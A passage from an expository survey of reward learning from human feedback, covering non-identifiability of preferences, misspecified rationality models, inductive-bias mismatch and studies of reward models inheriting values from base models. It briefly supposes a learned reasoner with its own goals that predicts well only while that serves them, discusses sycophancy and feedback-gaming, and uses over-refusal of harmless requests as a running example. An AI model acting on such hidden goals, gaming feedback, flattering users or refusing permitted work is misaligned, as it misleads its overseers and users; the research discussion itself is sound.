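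Simplicity still can't rule out the reversed pair, because two minus signs add very little complexity in any ordinary language. Assuming that people get what they want more often than they get the opposite is enough to rule it out, but that assumption is about the planner and can't be derived from the policy. The degenerate pairs are also easy to exclude one at a time, but each exclusion leaves similar pairs that must be excluded in turn.

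Looking inside the person's head might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand, which loses only if her opponent holds two particular cards. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out the odds, or she may be in love with him, take his confidence as a sign that he will win, and want to flatter him by losing. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. If she were a computer program, a programmer could check whether she computes her chances from the cards or from his manner. But this check works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and neurons have no such labels.

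### Assumptions that people share

People judge each other's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like.

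A language model could learn these assumptions from text, since people often call each other foolish in writing. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports two relevant experiments on five language models from 2024.

One experiment repeated a psychology study in which people ranked 47 choices between bundles of candy by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. Taking one candy over a bundle of two others, for instance, suggests a strong liking for that candy. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, and 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the candy. So the model had learned to infer preferences from choices much as people do.

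In the other experiment, the models had to predict people's real choices in almost ten thousand gambling problems. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule "take the gamble with the highest average payoff", while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When GPT-4o was asked to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what the humans had chosen.

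The reply is partly right. Language models do seem to absorb the assumption that people make about one another, but it is too generous, and a learner that relies on it will take some real mistakes for preferences. The stronger models leaned more toward the rational rule, so greater capability alone may not fix this. The candy task is also a limited test, because it involves judging how much a sensible chooser likes something but never whether a choice was a mistake.

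Even a model that perfectly predicted what people would call a mistake would not refute the theorem. People's judgments about mistakes are also behavior, and someone has to decide to trust them over other behavior. That decision is reasonable in practice, and a developer should write it down as an assumption.

### The assumption already in the formula

Most reward models already contain a normative assumption. Under Boltzmann rationality, people choose an option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably they pick the better one. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If the woman eats cake on 95% of nights, β = 1 implies that cake scores 2.9 points more than no cake, and β = 0.5 implies 5.9. With β = −1, cake scores 2.9 points less. All three values of β fit her behavior equally well, so the inference that she likes cake depends on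 the developer's choice of a positive β.

This choice excludes the reversed pair and is surely right for most people most of the time. But it treats every mistake as noise that shrinks as the stakes grow, and many human mistakes aren't like that. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans give an example of procrastination. A woman has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last possible day. After observing her relax for six days, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper. A second learner, which allows that she may give too much weight to the present, never becomes confident of that.

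False assumptions about what a person knows or can do have similar effects. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew it was closed infers that she wanted a walk. In an example from Freedman, Shah and Dragan's *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys the product in the flashy package because she had no real chance to judge the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't account for this infers that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case they describe, the robot takes her choice to be the worst one available and shifts its estimate strongly toward the opposite of her true reward.

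Predictive accuracy may not expose such errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes her goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how she pursues it would make it less accurate than the wrong model.

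### How much a small error matters

Any model of human choice will be somewhat wrong, so a developer needs to know whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that people's irrationality did much less harm than a false assumption about it. A learner that knew the type of irrationality could cope with it and sometimes learned more from it, while a learner that always assumed Boltzmann rationality did far worse.

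Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. When actions vary continuously, a real person can differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, and the inferred reward can still be wildly wrong. Their proof relies on a contrived person, whose quirks fall on exactly the actions that the learner happened to record. For more natural people they proved that

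$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\times \text{average error in the human model}$$

Here the error in the human model is the average KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) over the situations the person meets. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla more likely again.

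Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed short of the pad, so a learner that assumed near-perfect play inferred the wrong landing target. As the researchers moved the assumed model step by step toward how people really played, the error shrank without sudden jumps.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out exactly which errors each common model tolerates, given unlimited data. A learner that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality still identifies the best actions, provided that the real person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. The procrastinator breaks this condition because she relaxes on most days when she ought to work.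 If the learned reward also has to rank all policies correctly, this learner can safely be wrong only about β. None of the standard models is guaranteed to identify even the best actions if it is wrong about how heavily the person discounts the future.

These results count a reward as either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the size of the error and concluded that very mild errors in the human model can produce very large ones in the reward. They also object to the distance that Hong and colleagues used, which compares the numbers in two reward functions. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for cake are very close by that measure, but a helper would buy cake under the first and hide it under the second.

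The two groups disagree less than they appear to. In the Lunar Lander experiment, the only unknown was the horizontal position of the landing pad, so the learner could be wrong about where people wanted to land but could not infer that they wanted to crash. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the possible rewards can remove some of their counterexamples. A reward model built from a large neural network has no such limit, so their warning seems more relevant to it than the Lunar Lander result.

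Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, shows the same problem in preference data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes raters who favor answers that share the user's stated view. Balancing the topics doesn't remove this bias. If half the users support a policy and half oppose it, raters can still favor agreement in both halves, and the reward model can learn to score agreement highly. The paper conjectures that the effect is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. A developer could test this by having someone else rate the same answers.

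*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering β for comparisons in which bias is likely, instead of using one fixed value. A choice with β near zero barely changes the scores. This should help wherever the developer can tell which comparisons are likely to be biased, but the developer must again state what counts as a mistake to do so.

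## Predicting how the learner will fill the gaps

Even after a developer decides how to model raters' mistakes, two rules may fit every comparison equally well. The learner will follow one of them. If the developer can guess which, they know what to test first.

Take the two rules from the yogurt example, "refusing is good" and "refusing dangerous requests is good". Bayes' rule compares them by their odds:

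$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

If every comparison involves a dangerous request, the first fraction on the right-hand side is 1, and the prior odds decide.

Inductive bias mismatch is a difference between the learner's prior odds and people's. Suppose the learner favors the wrong rule 9 to 1 because it is simpler, while people favor the right one 99 to 1. Only a discriminating example, on which the two rules disagree, can change either ratio. This could be a harmless question with one helpful answer and one refusal. If raters make mistakes 10% of the time, the probability that they choose the helpful answer is 0.9 under the right rule and 0.1 under the wrong one, so each such choice multiplies the odds in favor of the right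 rule by nine.

| Evidence so far | Learner's odds | People's odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 for the wrong rule | 99 to 1 for the right rule |
| A million ordinary comparisons | 9 to 1 for the wrong rule | 99 to 1 for the right rule |
| One discriminating example | Even | 891 to 1 for the right rule |
| Two discriminating examples | 9 to 1 for the right rule | 8,019 to 1 for the right rule |

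The last row assumes that the raters chose correctly both times, which happens 81% of the time. If they choose wrongly once, the two examples cancel out and the learner is back where it started. If raters choose correctly only 60% of the time, a developer needs about 55 examples on average to move the learner as far as two correct ones do in the table.

In this calculation, even a learner whose prior favored the wrong rule a million to one would favor the right one after seven correctly labeled examples. As with the doll, the hard part is thinking of the examples. A real network could also learn more than two rules. It could treat two yogurt questions as exceptions to "refusing is good", so a developer should vary the examples.

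### How people generalize from a few examples

People often settle on a rule after three or four examples, and they tend to settle on the same one. Joshua Tenenbaum studied this in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999) with a game about numbers up to 100. He showed eight people a few numbers that a computer program accepted and asked how likely the program was to accept each of 30 others.

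After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers similar ratings, but rated numbers that seemed related, such as 8 and 17, slightly higher. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were almost certain that the program accepted only powers of two. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, they expected it to accept numbers within two or three of those they had seen.

Tenenbaum explained these patterns with a Bayesian model. It assumes that the examples are a random sample of the numbers the rule covers. If a rule h covers |h| numbers, including all n examples, it gives those examples the probability

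$$P(\text{examples} \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^{\,n}}$$

According to the size principle, a narrower rule that still covers the examples makes them more probable than a broader rule does, and this advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. If the program accepted all even numbers, four random examples would be unlikely to all be powers of two.

| Rule | Numbers covered | Probability of 16, 8, 2 and 64, relative to the first rule |
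|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 |
| Powers of two | 7 | About 2,600 |
| Powers of two except 4 and 32 | 5 | 10,000 |

The third rule fits the examples best, but people don't take it seriously. Tenenbaum called rules like it logically possible but psychologically implausible, and left them out of the 5,083 hypotheses in his model, which gives them a prior of zero. So the size principle explains why people choose a narrow rule, but it takes their prior to explain why that rule is also a natural one.

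The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%, and a version that always chose the narrowest rule instead of averaging over several accounted for 47%. Nina Poth (2022), in *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation*, argues that such models complement explanations based on similarity rather than replace them. The model is still useful here as a description of which rules people favor.

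A reward model gets no help from the size principle. Standard training asks how probable the rater's choice was, given the pair of responses. It never asks how probable it was that someone would collect that pair. Suppose half of all smiling, human-shaped things were puppets. Ten random examples would all be real people only about one time in a thousand, so a person who saw ten real people would suspect that the rule was about people. The Bradley–Terry formula ignores the coincidence. (The person could be wrong too, if the examples came from a photo archive that contained no puppets.)

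### The husky and the snow

Without a human prior, an image classifier can learn to recognize the background instead of the animal. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier trained to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like.

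Both "wolves look like this" and "wolves have snow around them" fit the 20 photographs perfectly. Someone who had never heard the word "wolf" would almost certainly choose the first, because they would expect the word to name the animal rather than the snow. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) attribute this ability to strong common-sense priors about the physical world and human behavior, which people get from evolution, experience or both. They argue that statistical learners rely mostly on correlations.

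The researchers made the husky classifier bad on purpose. They also gave it features from an early stage of an image network, which probably captured color and texture better than they captured animals. So the example illustrates the mechanism but can't show how often it causes trouble.

The study also shows how hard it is to guess a machine's rule from its answers alone. The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Only 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue, and 10 trusted the classifier. After the students saw which parts of each picture had influenced the answer, 25 mentioned snow and 3 still trusted it.

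The same paper describes a classifier, which nobody had sabotaged, that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly but only 57% of pages from religious and atheist websites. It had relied on details such as the authors' names. When the researchers removed many of these details by hand, accuracy fell to 89% on the held-out posts and rose to 69% on the websites. In this case the shortcut fit the data better, so the prior was only part of the problem.

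### Christiano's argument about priors

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a mismatch of this kind affects neural networks in general. He wrote that training a network implicitly uses a prior, but a strange one that depends on the details of training. It might favor the network with the smallest weights, or the one the training algorithm finds most easily. Neither is close to what a thoughtful person would believe after seeing the same data.

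One might hope that a sufficiently flexible learner would overcome a strange prior. The theory of universal priors makes this hope precise. A prior P is universal if, for every other prior Q that a computer could calculate, there is a positive constant c such that

$$P(x) > c\,Q(x) \quad \text{for every possible data set } x$$

So any outcome with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P, and with enough data P predicts about as well as Q. The predictions of any two universal priors therefore eventually converge.

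The learner can make many errors before then. Suppose Q is the human prior and c is 2 to the power of −1,000. The guarantee then allows the learner to do up to 1,000 bits worse than people in total. Giving the truth a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits of loss, so the learner could be confidently wrong about a hundred questions that people find easy. It also has to see answers to improve, so if nobody ever asks people about puppets, it can stay wrong about puppets forever.

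Christiano's next step is more speculative. A universal prior contains programs that are themselves learners with better priors. He imagines a programming language in which the programmer has to type every character ten times. A 1,000-character program would take 10,000 keystrokes. But if 200 characters are enough to define a better language, the programmer can type that definition in 2,000 keystrokes and then write the program normally in 1,000, for a total of 3,000. In the same way, he argues, the simplest explanation of a large data set may be an intelligent reasoner that predicts the data.

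How the system generalizes then depends on that reasoner. The reasoner might predict well where people can check the answer and badly elsewhere. It might even have its own goals and predict well only while that serves them.

Christiano called these problems huge obstructions in theory. He was unsure how serious they are in practice, but saw "a reasonable chance" that they would cause real trouble. He also considered the objection that if neural networks are the method that works, safe and unsafe systems will both use them and have the same disadvantage. He still concluded that the prior was worth fixing directly, by having the learner use one drawn from people's own judgments.

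The first half of the argument matters more for today's reward models, because a model can give refusals higher scores for the wrong reason without containing a reasoner.

### What pulls a network toward the wrong rule

To predict a particular error, a developer needs to know something about what networks learn easily. For example, networks tend to continue trends in straight lines. Leike and colleagues pointed this out in 2018, when most networks used activation functions made of straight segments. Far from the training data, such a network's output changes at a constant rate, so an extreme input can push its estimated reward toward positive or negative infinity.

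Suppose raters compare answers of 50 to 300 words and prefer longer ones, and a model fits their choices by adding 0.01 points per word. If the model extends this trend in a straight line, it scores a 5,000-word answer 47 points higher than a 300-word one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies that people will almost certainly prefer the longer answer, even though most of them would stop reading long before the end.

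This warning is partly out of date. Current reward models are mostly transformers, which typically rescale their internal activations before computing a score, so the score can't grow forever. But the comparisons don't show where people stop preferring longer responses, so a developer should still expect the model to continue trends too far.

Another tendency is to prefer simple solutions. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain this with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models such as neural networks. They compare a simple solution that people don't want with a complex one that they do. After n records, a Bayesian learner's log-odds are approximately

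$$\log \frac{P(\text{simple})}{P(\text{complex})} \approx n\,(\ell_{\text{complex}} - \ell_{\text{simple}}) + (\lambda_{\text{complex}} - \lambda_{\text{simple}})\log n$$

Here ℓ is a solution's average loss per record, which is lower when the solution fits better. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the solution's complexity. It is low when the network's weights can change in many ways without making the fit worse.

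Suppose the complex solution's loss is lower by 0.01 per record and its λ is higher by 10. The learner then favors the simple solution, despite its worse fit, until there are about 9,100 records.

In the refusal example, with 10% label noise, a gap of 0.01 means about one record in 176 is a discriminating example. The learner would therefore need about 52 of them to reach a different conclusion, compared with two in the earlier table. The earlier calculation is best treated as a lower limit.

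When both solutions fit ordinary data equally well, the formula's first term is zero, but the second grows with the amount of data. If the values of λ differ by 1, the formula multiplies the odds in favor of the simple solution by n, the number of records. This happens because a network can implement each rule with many settings of its weights, some of them only approximately right. More data rule out the approximate settings, and the complex rule loses a larger share of its settings. So although more ordinary data never change the odds between two fixed rules, they can raise the odds that a network learns the simpler one.

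These results hold for Bayesian learners, but networks are usually trained differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in which the two behaved alike. Small transformers learning a regression task first approached a simpler solution that generalized, then moved to a more complex one that fit better but memorized the training tasks. Simplicity often makes a network useful, as it did there, but it does harm when what people want is complicated. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that human values are complicated because they involve many exceptions and subtle distinctions.

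### The case for shared concepts

Whether a rule is simple depends on the concepts a learner already has. "Refuse dangerous requests" is complicated for a network that starts from raw text, but simple for one that already has a concept of danger. If large models learn the same concepts as people, their priors may be much closer to people's than the husky example suggests.

John Wentworth wrote in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that a perfect simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the information about its trees, but finding the trees in it would be hard. By contrast, in neural networks with different designs and training data, researchers have found single neurons, or simple combinations of a few, that respond to trees.

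He explained this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and drops the rest. The exact position of a molecule in a tree makes no predictable difference a mile away, but the presence of the tree may. A learner with limited memory therefore has good reason to use the concept. According to an entry on *natural abstraction* at the forum LessWrong, the natural abstraction hypothesis is that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will learn approximately the same concepts.

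Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that networks trained to predict the world would also contain a simple representation of human values. He later raised his estimate to at least 85% for the narrower claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He was less sure about the values themselves.

However, he was much less confident that a model trained on human feedback would use that representation. He put the chance at 10–20%, assuming the representation exists. Feedback is only a proxy for what people want, and a model could score better by learning how people produce the feedback, including their mistakes. His hopeful scenario needs feedback good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the model to learn the process behind it. He acknowledged that such feedback may not exist.

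The evidence for shared concepts has grown since then. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models trained on different languages, or on images instead of text, represent meaning with a common structure, and that this structure is growing. It lists three proposed explanations: few representations work for many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find them, and networks prefer simple solutions, which makes their representations more alike.

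*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) describes image networks that predict a substantial part of the activity in the visual areas of macaque monkeys, although nobody trained them to. Early stages of the networks best match early visual areas, and later stages match later ones. The match is incomplete but improving.

The most direct evidence about few-example learning comes from *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (Lepori, Johnston and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave five small base models lists of four words from a category, such as four birds or four prime numbers. People had supplied the categories and their members. Reading a list raised the models' probabilities for other members of the category more than for unrelated words.

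To see how the models did this, Lepori and colleagues averaged the models' internal representations of the four words and fitted one fixed transformation that strengthens some features and weakens others. It predicted how the models represented the shared category, even for categories left out of the fitting. A transformation that could vary with the list did no better. So the models seem to have learned in general which features matter, for instance that being a bird usually matters more than having a vowel as the second letter. This is much like a human prior. However, the test used only familiar categories, and the order of the words had a large effect.

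Other experiments found that models can have the right concepts and not use them. In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025), Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues gave five language models Tenenbaum's number game and a version about cities. When they only asked whether another number or city belonged, they found no strong sign of the size principle. When they first listed each number's properties, GPT-4o's answers came close to people's. Gaps in the models' knowledge did not explain the difference.

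Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that people generalized from a single number but OpenAI's o1-mini rarely did. They compared several versions of Tenenbaum's model with each set of answers. The version with no prior matched o1-mini's answers best and people's worst. All of these language models are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well behave differently.

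Concepts should also converge more easily than values. A model with a mistaken concept of a tree will make bad predictions about forests, and training will correct it. If a reward model gives smiles too much weight, the only evidence against it is in people's choices, and training can correct the error only if someone collects the choices that reveal it.

### What each side predicts

Researchers can test a particular reward model without settling the general question, because the two views predict different results on cases the preference data do not cover.

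| Question | If the priors are mismatched | If concepts are shared and the reward uses them |
|---|---|---|
| What happens with a larger base model and the same comparisons? | Absurd errors persist, though they may change | Absurd errors become rarer |
| Do reward models with different base models agree? | Often not | Yes, and they agree with people |
| How many discriminating examples does a correction take? | Many, and each gap needs its own | A few, which also correct related gaps |
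| What errors remain? | Simple, visible features replace what people care about | Mostly biases of the raters, such as favoring long answers |

The disagreements that Eisenstein and colleagues found between reward models fit the middle column better, though those models were small by current standards and many of the disagreements may have been minor. A reward model's tendency to score long answers higher fits either column, so it is weak evidence for both.

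The shared-concepts view is most convincing about the puppets. A reward model built from a large language model might well give them a low score without a single example. The view offers much less guidance about the refusals. A large model already has the concepts of "refusal" and "dangerous request", so it can easily express either rule. A model that understands yogurt perfectly could still prefer the refusal, and a developer should test that case first.

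## Measuring the values a reward model takes from its base model

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a trained language model and replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score. The language model has its own tendencies, which may determine the reward model's values where the human comparisons used in training do not. A researcher can check this by training two reward models, built from different language models, on the same comparisons and looking for differences in their scores.

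Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* and found the clearest evidence so far that a learner's prior fills the gaps in the data. They used exhaustive token search, which several of them had introduced in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025).

### Exhaustive token search

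A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, such as a short word, a piece of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Google's Gemma models have about 256,000 tokens in their vocabulary and Meta's Llama 3 models about 128,000. That is few enough to test every one:

1. Choose a question that calls for a value judgment and that one word can answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
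2. Give the reward model this question with a single token as the answer, and record the score.
3. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary, including emoji, foreign words and scraps of computer code.
4. Sort the tokens by score.

This gives a complete ranking of the possible one-token answers.

The 2025 study applied the method to ten reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. One developer had trained two of them on the same preference data. The model built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", followed by "felicity" and more spellings of "love". "Freedom" was not in its top twenty. The model built on Llama ranked three spellings of "freedom" first and "LOVE" fourth, but it scored "freedom" only slightly higher than "LOVE", at 3.36 to 3.25. By the Bradley–Terry formula, those scores predict that about 53% of people would choose "freedom" over "LOVE".

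Neither answer is absurd, since thoughtful people disagree about whether love or freedom matters more. But the same comparisons led to both rankings, so the comparisons can't explain why the rankings differ. The result matters because it shows that the difference came from the base model.

Some of the study's other rankings were much stranger. Christian and colleagues compared the models with EloEverything, a website where more than 12,000 people had judged pairs of about 7,500 things, people and ideas from Wikipedia. People ranked "Universe" first, while the models on average ranked it around 320th. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first. Most people would call that absurd, and the base model doesn't explain it, because none of the other Llama-based models ranked "Sports bra" first.

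The models also ranked "Black people" about 6,600th on average, while the website's users ranked it about 200th. The researchers suspect that the preference data mention such groups mostly in answers that raters rejected. If so, this error came from the preference data and not from the base model. The website's users are volunteers who don't represent the general population, so a difference from their ranking isn't always an error.

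### Ten reward models and 54 questions

In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, because a single version could give a misleading result. Four of the models were built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. Half of the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. To measure values rather than single words, they used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern a person's own goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships.

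When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. Reward models tend to score common words higher whatever the question, so the reversal helps rule out a general preference for certain words. A model that merely favored the word "freedom" would rank it higher as an answer to both questions.

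The average difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap considerably. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Communion words outnumbered agency words in both groups, but the choice of base model changed by how much.

The researchers also tested five moral categories from a second dictionary. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went the same way for both questions, so they may reflect a preference for certain words more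 than a difference in values.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the difference comes from the base models, it should exist before anyone trains them on preferences. Christian and colleagues therefore measured the probability that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model assigned to each word as an answer. They found the same difference between agency and communion, both in the versions trained to follow instructions, from which developers build these reward models, and in the earlier versions trained only to predict text.

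They then looked for the largest differences between the two language models. Suppose a developer trains a language model π₁ to earn a reward r while staying close to how it started, and gets a new model π₂. In theory, the reward for an answer y is

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y)}{\pi_1(y)} + \text{constant}$$

where β sets how strongly the reward changes the model. The formula can be applied to any two language models, even if nobody made one from the other. It then gives the reward that would have turned the first into the second, and exhaustive token search can rank every token by it.

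In practice, answers that neither model would ever give can dominate this ranking. Suppose Gemma gives a scrap of code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a billion. The logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. If Gemma says "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama says it 50% of the time, the logarithm is only 1.6. The researchers fixed this by weighting each token by its average probability under the two models:

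$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. "Freedom" now scores 0.48, and the code fragment scores almost zero.

They checked this score on a case with a known answer. They trained a copy of Gemma to reply with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared it with the original. Those ten words had the ten highest scores.

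In the comparison of the real Gemma and Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 shared tokens. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a pair of asterisks used for formatting. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models compared, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. The larger models did not converge on this preference, even though models may come to share more concepts as they grow.

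### Training on the same comparisons

The ten leading reward models came from several developers who used different data and methods, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and used the same comparisons and settings for both. For one pair, they used Skywork, a public data set of about 77,000 comparisons, and saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps.

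The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 steps, and then stayed about the same until training ended at step 9,578. During training, the Gemma-based model moved agency words such as "choice" up its ranking and moved "neighbors" and "volunteers" down. The Llama-based model moved "families" and "compromises" up and "accuracy" down.

Reward models were also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second data set. The source of the data mattered little, but the gap shrank as the number of comparisons grew. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely overcome the difference between Gemma and Llama, and in two other cases the gap remained.

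| Base models | Comparisons | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 77,000 | Narrower, but still there |
| Gemma and Llama | 106,000 | Much narrower |
| Qwen and Llama | 106,000 | Still open |
| Gemma and Llama, with regularization | More than 630,000 | Still wide |

These comparisons narrowed the gap, unlike the comparisons of people with chairs in the doll example, so they probably contain some weak evidence about agency and communion. Examples that separate the two, such as pairs in which one answer favors independence and the other favors family, might narrow the gap faster, but the researchers didn't test this.

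Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Qwen-based reward model favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and training on the Skywork data didn't reduce this at all.

The models in the last row came from another group, which had trained them with a method that preserves the base model's ability to write text. This method plausibly also preserves the base model's values, but Christian and colleagues didn't separate its effect from the base model's. The "love" and "freedom" pair belongs to the same series, so the training method may have made inheritance unusually strong in the most memorable example.

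### What one-word answers can show

The search covers every possible one-token answer, so its results don't depend on which answers a researcher thought of or how a chatbot happened to reply. If two reward models rank "love" and "freedom" differently, the difference comes from the models themselves.

These results are harder to apply to ordinary use, because raters mostly compare answers of several sentences or more, which makes a one-word answer out of distribution. A high score for "freedom" doesn't show how the model would score advice to a woman deciding whether to take a job abroad or stay near her parents. The advice might mention both freedom and family several times, and its score could depend mainly on something else.

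Formatting can affect a reward model's scores. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, and found that the Gemma-based model gave "LOVE" about 4.6 points by itself and 9.0 with asterisks around it. "LOVE" and "miracle" differed by only 0.7 points, so for this model the asterisks mattered much more than the choice between those two words.

These longer searches showed broadly the same patterns as the one-word answers, but Christian and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They expect the differences to carry over to chatbots trained with these reward models, though they didn't train any chatbots to check. There is also some evidence of inheritance in full-length answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that reward models rank text from their own base model's family slightly higher on average.

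### How training on one value changes others

A base model can also affect how a reward model generalizes from its training comparisons, because the base model's prior may link one value to another. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured such links in language models, not reward models.

The researchers took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. One is giving honest feedback on creative work even when the writer hopes for praise. Another is helping with low-risk requests instead of refusing because of some very unlikely misuse, which would cover the question about yogurt. For each of the 49 values with enough examples in public preference data, they collected 4,000 comparisons. They then trained a separate copy of a language model on each value using direct preference optimization, which learns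 from comparisons without a separate reward model. They did this with four base models and repeated it with sample answers instead of comparisons.

To test the results, they wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions. Another language model judged how well each copy followed each of the 66 values, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a is the score for a value before training and a′ the score after, the transfer is

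$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model scores 0.6 on honest feedback. If training it on some other value raises the score to 0.7, the model has gained a quarter of the 0.4 it could gain, and G is 0.25. If the score falls to 0.45, the model has lost a quarter of its original 0.6, and G is −0.25. Training directly on a value produced an average transfer to that same value of 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the base model and method.

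The researchers then tried to predict the whole table of 49 trained and 66 tested values without using the training results. One method used a standard text-comparison model to measure how similar the values' written descriptions were in meaning. This similarity barely predicted how much training on one value affected another, with a correlation of 0.05.

The best methods compared what happened inside the language model. In one, the base model wrote some answers that followed a value and others that went against it. The researchers averaged its internal activations over each group and subtracted one average from the other. Two values counted as similar if these differences pointed in similar directions. These methods reached a correlation of 0.45. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because the measures give each pair of values a single similarity score, while training on value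 A can affect value B more than the reverse.

The correlation of 0.05 suggests that a developer can't rely on the meanings of values to predict how training one will affect another. Training a model to admit mistakes, for example, may not make it more candid about what it doesn't know, even though many people would expect it to. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training language models to be more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

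Examples of behavior are more useful than definitions. The text-comparison model did much better with sample answers than with descriptions. Two values with very different definitions may lead to similar answers, perhaps because both involve agreeing with the user or adding warnings. Training seems to respond to what the answers have in common.

The researchers had removed near-duplicates from their list of values, so they hardly tested whether values with almost the same meaning move together, though they may well do so. Even a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. A developer could use the result to decide which values to test first, but would still have to test them.

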